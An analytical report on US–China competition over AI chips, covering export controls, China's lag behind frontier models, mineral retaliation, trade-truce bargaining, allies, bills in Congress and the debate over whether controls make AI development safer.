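Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that any distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree" to Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index and first on a test of web design. His argument is plausible because copying alone is unlikely to make a model as good as the ones it copies. But distillation may still have saved Moonshot months of development. Settling the question would require access to Moonshot's training data.

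### Enough chips in one place

National chip totals can overstate how much a shortage limits China. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but argued that the important question is whether China can gather enough of them for one developer to compete.

Chinese companies clearly have access to enough chips to train the kinds of models they have been training. Nvidia sold China hundreds of thousands of H800s and A800s before the 2023 export rules, and Chinese companies have also rented newer chips abroad. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, 2,000 H800s could train Kimi K2 Thinking in about two months. The same chips would take 20 years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4.

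That second figure is also a reason not to read too much into training compute. If both estimates are right, GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the compute. The largest American training runs have so far given their developers less of an advantage than their size suggests, which has helped developers who couldn't afford runs that large.

CSIS expects this to change. If a frontier training run needs millions of chips, a mixture of smuggled, rented and domestic ones will no longer be enough. America's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, already has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, more than half of what ChinaTalk estimates for the whole of China. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert takes a similar view of the long run but stresses money over chips. He calls the outcome "more of an economics question rather than an ability one", because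 revenue pays for further investment. He also expects closed developers to gain from training directly on feedback from their users, which is harder to copy than a published method.

### Tests that flatter followers

Public benchmarks may understate the gap. Their questions are published, so developers can tune a model to them, either deliberately or by accidentally including the answers in its training data. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. Across 17 benchmarks compared in 2026, open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Some of this difference may arise because outside companies host the open models for private testing, and a badly configured server can make a model perform worse.

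Chinese developers don't seem to exaggerate their own results more than American ones do. SPAR Research (2026) compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent tests of the same models. The developers' figures were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between the two countries. But a model tuned to a public test will score well whoever runs it, so this comparison would not reveal that kind of bias. SPAR Research also found that the measured gap between the two countries varied almost fivefold depending on the metric.

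The table also misses some of the American lead because it counts every lag from a public release, and American companies sometimes hold back their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons. If a company has a model for three months before releasing it, the real lag is three months longer than the measured one, unless the Chinese developer also held its model back.

### What Chinese developers say about shortages

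Executives at the leading Chinese companies have said fairly consistently that they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because they were half as efficient in model design and training and half as efficient in their use of data. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on V3.2 attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to less training compute.

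Moonshot's staff told users in an online discussion in November 2025 that they trained on H800s and had fewer and weaker chips than their American rivals, but put every one to good use. Zhipu limited new subscriptions to its coding service in January 2026 because it couldn't serve more users. At a conference in Beijing that month, its founder, Tang Jie, said the gap with the United States might be widening, despite the success of Chinese open models. Lin Junyang, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that serving customers used most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its own to research.

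Company executives have reasons to claim a shortage, which excuses a weaker product and may help persuade Beijing to let in more Nvidia chips. The V3.2 report is harder to dismiss, since DeepSeek had little to gain from pointing out its own model's faults. Zhipu turned away paying customers, which is stronger evidence than a statement from its staff would be.

Moonshot reportedly fears that losing its overseas chips would double the time between its major releases, to a year or more. In the earlier example of a developer that is two months behind on each release day, moving from a release every six months to one a year would raise the average lag from five months to eight. The lag would peak at 14 months, just before each release.

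### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

Many people believe that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese developers to become more efficient. The most detailed study to look for this effect in data is *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), which examines what software developers copied and what researchers wrote about.

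For the first part, they counted how often developers on the code-sharing site GitHub copied, or "forked", AI projects in the weeks around four American policy events:

- the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022
- the first chip controls, in October 2022
- the tighter controls of October 2023
- the further controls of December 2024

Developers the study associated with China increased their copying of projects related to language models by 0.143 forks per project per week, compared with 0.012 for developers it associated with the United States. The study used other software projects as a comparison group to remove the effect of changes across all of GitHub.

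They could not see where developers lived, so they used the time of day, assigning copies made up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub records time in UTC, so the hours assigned to China run from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing. Those hours also cover the whole European working day and the morning in New York, so a surge of interest in Berlin or Bangalore would be counted as Chinese.

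The timing is also a problem because DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls. That is within the five-week window if the window covers time both before and after the event. The release gave Chinese developers an obvious reason to copy AI projects that month, even without the controls. The CHIPS Act did not limit the chips that China could buy.

In the second part, which is closer to the question of efficiency, Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for terms such as "quantization", "low-rank adaptation" and "memory footprint", in six groups of topics. They tracked the difference between the Chinese and American counts from the third quarter of 2022, just before the first controls. The difference grew, and they interpreted this as a shift in China's relative emphasis.

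But a difference in counts also grows when a country publishes more of everything. Suppose each country published 100 papers on efficiency per quarter in 2022, a tenth of its AI research. If Chinese AI research then tripled and American AI research doubled, with efficiency still a tenth of both, the counts would be 300 and 200. The difference would rise from zero to 100 although neither country had changed its priorities. Jin and colleagues show that Chinese AI research did grow faster than American research in these years. The share of each country's AI papers that deal with efficiency would be a better measure.

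Even a real shift would show only that Chinese researchers paid more attention to efficiency. A more direct test compares models trained with similar compute. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations for the version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B released in July 2025 and 4.9 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI released two weeks later. The Chinese model scored 145 and the American one 140. This fits the claim, but the margins of error overlap. Alibaba's model is also almost twice as large and may have gained from distillation or tuning to public tests, and OpenAI had less reason to put its best methods into a model it was giving away.

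Chinese developers have probably become more efficient, and a shortage of chips is a plausible motive. The evidence does not show that the controls caused this improvement, or that Chinese developers are now more efficient than American ones, who also have a strong reason to save compute because they spend tens of billions of dollars on it. When DeepSeek publishes an efficient method, a company with ten times as many chips can apply it to all of them.

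### China without the controls

The effect of the controls is the difference between China's actual lag and the lag it would have had without them, but only the actual lag can be measured. If Chinese models would otherwise have been two months behind, a lag of seven months means that the controls added five months. If they would have been seven months behind anyway, because Chinese companies had less money and started later, the controls had no effect. The controls even helped China if its developers learned something from scarcity that they would not have learned otherwise.

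Epoch AI's index can't be used to compare China's lag before and after the controls, because it begins in January 2023, three months after the first controls. The lag shrank from its peak of 14 months in 2024. This could mean that the controls failed, or equally that Chinese companies, new to language models, were catching up quickly and would have caught up completely with more chips.

Comparisons with other countries are not much better. The French developer Mistral could buy any chip it could afford, yet its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below the DeepSeek V3 update from two months earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Access to chips is evidently not enough to put a developer near the frontier. But Europe has no company with Alibaba's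 resources, and the American developers with the most compute mostly keep their best models closed, so neither comparison shows what ByteDance or DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips.

The controls have also changed too often to allow a clear comparison of before and after. Nvidia could sell China the H800 until late 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, and chips stay useful for years, so a model released in 2025 may depend more on chips bought in 2023 than on the rules in force at its release. From 2025 onwards, Beijing's own import limits make the effect of the export controls even harder to isolate.

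Supporters of the controls therefore emphasize that the lead has lasted since 2023 and expect the worst shortages to come as training runs grow. Critics argue that a lead of a few months is too short to justify the lost sales and the help given to Huawei. The seven-month lag is consistent with both views because each side is guessing how far behind China would have been without the controls.

The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres may offer a better test, because it cuts off Chinese developers' rented chips on a known date and some developers rent far more than others. If the heavy renters start to release models less often than companies that rely on chips inside China, the shortage is the likely cause. The comparison will fail if Beijing lets in the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong at the same time and gives them to the companies that lost the most rented chips.

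## How governments have built strategy around chips

Since 2022, American chip policy has alternated between denying China the compute to match American AI and keeping the world, including China, dependent on American chips. China has responded by controlling exports of minerals that chip makers need and by funding its own supply chain. Since 2025, both governments have traded some of their controls for concessions, under a truce that now runs until 10 January 2027.

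### Denial and dependence

Three weeks before the first chip controls, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made the case for denying China advanced chips. Earlier policy had aimed to keep the United States a couple of generations ahead, but Sullivan said that for advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". CSIS describes the controls as half of a strategy to limit China's computing power while increasing America's through subsidies and partnerships. The planners reason that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work, might dominate for a century.

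In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued for keeping China dependent on American technology, saying the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". He was adopting the chip makers' argument that selling to China keeps customers away from Huawei. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has the most to gain from ending the export controls, has long made this argument and called the controls a failure in May 2025.

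| Date | American decision | Strategy it mainly served |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 and October 2023 | Limits on chip sales to China | Denial |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with limits for most countries | Denial |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Denial |
| May 2025 | Decision to drop the Diffusion Rule; large Gulf chip deals | Dependence |
| July 2025 | Programme to export complete American AI systems | Dependence |
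| August and December 2025 | Agreements to sell China the H20, then the H200 | Dependence |
| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres with large Chinese customers | Denial |

The two strategies can coexist if they apply to different countries. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed exporting to allies and tightening enforcement against rivals. The strategies conflict over China, where dependence on American chips is harder to create in practice because the Chinese government has recognized the risk and restricted imports of both chips that the US offered.

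Selling chips to China also gives the United States less leverage than it seems to. A chip already in Shanghai keeps working for years after sales stop, whereas an American cloud company can cut off access to a rented chip the same day. A policy meant to keep China dependent should therefore favor rentals, yet in 2026 the administration licensed sales of the H200 and then restricted rentals.

### China's mineral controls

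China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of both metals, antimony and very hard materials such as synthetic diamond. In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, it began requiring licences for seven of the rare earths, a group of metals whose refining China dominates.

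An AI processor is mostly silicon, so these materials reach chip production indirectly:

| Material | Use in chips and data centres |
|---|---|
| Gallium | Power converters, radio chips and some of the lasers that link servers |
| Germanium | Optical fibre and some high-speed communication chips |
| Yttrium | Coatings that protect the inside of etching machines from plasma |
| Cerium | Polishing compounds for wafers and glass |
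| Dysprosium and terbium | Heat-resistant magnets for precision motors |

Chip makers need only small quantities of these minerals, so they can stockpile them or pay several times the usual price, which limits the damage. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01% of GDP. Traders also found ways around China's ban, as they had with the controls on Nvidia's chips. In July 2025 Reuters reported that unusually large amounts of antimony were reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico.

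Rare earths gave Beijing far more leverage because car makers needed magnets immediately. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May 2025 because of a magnet shortage.

In October 2025 China extended its export controls to five more rare earths and, like the American foreign direct product rules, to some goods made abroad. A magnet made in Japan would need a Chinese licence if listed rare earths from China made up at least 0.1% of its value. Officials would review licence applications case by case when the final use was making logic chips at 14 nm or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the machines that produce either. China could then have slowed production at TSMC or Samsung even if it sold nothing directly to either company.

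### Investigations and state money

China has also used its regulators against American chip companies. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. In December 2024 it opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia over a takeover it had approved in 2020, and in September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding against the company during trade talks in Madrid. That month it began an anti-dumping investigation into American analogue chips, simpler chips that handle signals such as sound and voltage. Whatever their legal merits, these cases give China leverage, because Washington's negotiators have to offer something in return for ending them.

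State funding is the longer-term response. China's main chip investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (roughly $48 billion) in 2024. Local governments have also reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips, which helps offset the cost of the chips' higher power use.

Beijing has also reorganised the officials in charge. In 2023 it created a Central Science and Technology Commission, led by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang. According to CSIS, Ding also runs the group that approves chip mergers and directs research money to "bottleneck technologies", so one person can fund a breakthrough and then merge companies to exploit it. Huawei plans to remove American components and design software from its supply chain. The software may be the hardest to replace because it depends on decades of manufacturing knowledge.

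### How controls entered the trade talks

American officials long described export controls as a security matter that was not negotiable, but that changed in 2025. In late May, while China was slow to issue rare-earth export licences, Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after talks in London produced an agreement on minerals. Later that month it promised to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in Geneva and London.

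A larger exchange followed in September 2025, when BIS issued the Affiliates Rule to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through subsidiaries. The rule covered any company at least half owned by listed ones. China expanded its rare-earth controls ten days later, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. He and President Xi Jinping settled the dispute in South Korea on 30 October. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended its new rare-earth controls. The White House also said China would end its investigations of American chip companies.

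The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but both sides extended it by two months. Bessent had said the extension would give them more time to negotiate, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). The table draws on that article as well as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

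| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| American Affiliates Rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese rare-earth controls of October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese rare-earth licences of April 2025 | In force |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on exports of dual-use goods to American military users | In force |
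| Chinese tariff on American goods | 24% suspended until 10 January 2027; 10% still charged |

"Dual-use" goods have both civilian and military uses. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) points out that the ban on sales to military users comes from the same 2024 notice as the suspended metals ban, so the military ban is easy to overlook.

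Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on overseas data centres took effect. The truce survived, but the chip disputes remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to agree on. The two governments are negotiating reciprocal tariff cuts. Ng puts the package at $30 billion and AsiaOne puts it at $60 billion. The two figures would agree if each country cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods.

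January could be difficult for trade between the United States and China. China has said it may change its own tariffs if the United States uses Section 301 to replace the US tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down. The United States has since proposed such a tariff on China of up to 20%, and the comment period on the proposal closes five days before the truce ends.

### Should controls be for sale?

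The argument for using American chip controls as a bargaining chip is that they take years to work, while China's mineral controls do damage within weeks. A president who can reopen closed car factories by licensing an older chip may see that as a good trade. Bessent and Lutnick have both defended the H20 decision as part of a wider bargain.

In July 2025, Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and other former officials and security experts called the H20 decision "a strategic misstep". Bargaining away export controls also rewards retaliation, since Beijing learned in 2025 that restricting minerals could win back access to technology. And Washington will find it harder to ask the Netherlands to give up sales for security when it is prepared to resume its own as part of a trade deal.

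Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that both Biden and Trump overestimated the value of withholding or trading chips, because hardware is not a permanent chokepoint. Smugglers get round the controls, developers find methods that need less compute, and countries benefit from spreading AI through their economies as well as from having the best model. Chatham House proposes adding limits on large training runs, controls on who can use powerful models and at what scale, and identity checks for cloud customers, all coordinated with allies.

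The criticism of Washington's inconsistency is convincing, but the chokepoint argument is weaker. DeepSeek's founder named chips as the company's main constraint despite its efficiency. If the chokepoint is temporary, that could be a reason to trade the controls away soon, while China would still make concessions to have them eased. That decision depends on how long the controls will remain effective, which is also the main question in the dispute over Chinese self-sufficiency.

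### What Washington asks of its allies

The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines followed an unpublished understanding that the two governments reached with Washington in January 2023. Both had to weigh cooperation against sales to China, a large market that provided roughly a third of ASML's system sales in 2025.

Cooperation can also expose an ally to Chinese retaliation. On 30 September 2025, a day after the Affiliates Rule took effect, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips with a Chinese owner on the Entity List. The government had its own concerns about Nexperia's management. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and car makers in several countries ran short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order seven weeks later.

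South Korea is vulnerable to American export controls because its companies own factories in China that need American machines and spare parts. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi. By common estimates, each site produces around 40% of its company's output of that type of memory. The United States used to let the companies import this equipment under a standing authorisation, but it ended this at the end of 2025 and granted licences for 2026 instead. Annual renewal gives Washington a regular opportunity to put pressure on Seoul, and makes it risky for either company to modernise its Chinese factory.

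Taiwan enforces American export controls and has added some of its own. In June 2025 it began requiring licences for exports to Huawei and SMIC. It is more reluctant to move production to the United States, as Washington wants. Many Taiwanese believe that their factories give other countries a reason to defend the island, an idea known as the "silicon shield". In September 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that half of the chips America needs should be made in the United States, and Taiwan's government refused. Taiwan's investment agreement of January 2026 partly meets his aim, but Taiwan still wants to keep TSMC's newest processes at home.

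### The Gulf deals

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the main test of the dependence strategy. Both have cheap energy and ample capital, and both have bought technology from Huawei. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building there. If those were B300s, the annual figure would be about a hundred times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed. The approvals that followed were much smaller.

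David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that denying chips to the Gulf states would push them towards China. Senate Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, replied that the chips could end up helping China anyway. The deals reduce that risk by leaving American companies in charge of most of the hardware, but they put valuable computing capacity in a region where the United States has less control over physical security.

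Dependence on American technology can worry the countries that accept it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and allied governments lost access without warning. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that access to frontier AI is now a privilege that can disappear within days.

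They doubt that most countries can train competitive models, since the United States and China control about 90% of the relevant computing power. They recommend negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional computing centres and local control over the machines that run models. They also suggest keeping open-weight models in reserve. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that follows this advice because it distrusts the United States may come to rely partly on Chinese developers.

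### Bills before Congress

Congress is trying to limit the president's freedom to relax export controls. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that House Republicans released the final text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026, with three chip measures in it. A vote was possible that week, and the bill still needed to pass both chambers and get Trump's signature. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so adding measures to it is a good way to pass ones that might fail alone.

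The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) identifies the three:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require companies to check that exported AI chips stay where they are authorised to be.
- **The Match Act** concerns chipmaking machines, including ASML's, and is meant to bring allies' controls into line with American ones.

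The first would change less for Chinese buyers than it seems to, because BIS already refuses Blackwell licences by default. Its main effect would be to stop Trump from offering those chips in trade talks. The H200 is a generation older, so licensed sales of it could apparently continue.

Location checks could work by timing a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

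greatest possible distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is no more than 200 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a distant chip can't appear close unless someone extracts its secret key. This location check doesn't show who is using the chip, so it would do little to stop illegal rentals.

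Nvidia has opposed building remote "kill switches" into its chips, and location checks can also make customers suspicious. China's internet regulator cited American proposals for tracking chips when it summoned the company over the H20 in 2025. Location checks make denial easier to enforce, but they could weaken the dependence strategy.

The Gain AI Act has had less success. It would have required chip makers to serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its 2025 defence bill, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support and Congress removed it. A month later, BIS adopted a narrower version as a condition of H200 licences, which the next administration could drop more easily than a law.

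In July, Beijing denounced the three proposed US chip curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). If they become law before 10 January, Chinese negotiators will have a new grievance that Trump cannot easily settle in a deal.

### Do controls make AI safer?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the best-known advocate of controls on safety grounds, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that withholding chips from autocracies would give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had similarly argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a healthy lead would leave room to slow down at the most dangerous stage. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would also benefit commercially from the controls.

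Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo argue in *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race* (2025) that export controls intensify the rivalry and damage the cooperation that both countries need to manage AI's risks. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would raise the risks of war and of losing control of the technology.

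A model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), helps show where the two sides disagree. Two teams race to build a powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking less care. The leader's level of care, *s*, ranges from 0 to 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. The leader is ahead by Δ, in the same units as *s*. Enmity, *e*, is how much each team minds the other winning, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

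The follower can overtake only by cutting its own care to just below *s* − Δ. It then gets a payoff of about *s* − Δ, because it benefits only if there is no disaster. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as the second payoff is at least as large, which gives

*s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*

The leader can therefore afford more care when its lead is large and less when enmity is high. The numbers below are invented:

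| Case | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's care | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Controls widen the lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Controls also raise enmity | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |

In this model, controls make the world safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. Amodei and Aschenbrenner emphasise the effect on the lead, while Graylin and Triolo emphasise the effect on enmity, and nobody has measured either well.

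The model also treats the leader as a single team, but an American developer's closest rival is often another American developer. A lead over China therefore gives it no time to be careful unless the other American developers slow down too. Pausing also uses up the lead, so a country five months ahead that pauses for three has two months left.

Controls could also help a future treaty. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is unusually easy to regulate, because large clusters can be detected, chips can be counted and withheld, and only a few companies can make them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want an international ban on developing superintelligence, with large numbers of chips kept only in monitored sites. Such a ban would require records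 of where chips are, and location checks could begin to provide them.

But the same controls give China reasons to build factories outside that small group of companies and to hide what it has. CSIS expects it to conceal large clusters, perhaps at industrial sites that use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, and warns that the United States might learn of major Chinese advances one or two years late. Inspectors would then find a treaty much harder to verify than if TSMC made nearly every advanced chip.

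Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take a position between the two camps in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They support tracking chips to keep them from terrorists and rogue states, but warn that a country seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would invite rivals to sabotage its projects.

The Shenzhen summit offers a little evidence that controls don't rule out agreement. Trump and Xi agreed there to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), just after Washington had tightened its chip restrictions. But such a promise is easy to make, and a stronger test would be whether either government accepts inspections of its own data centres.
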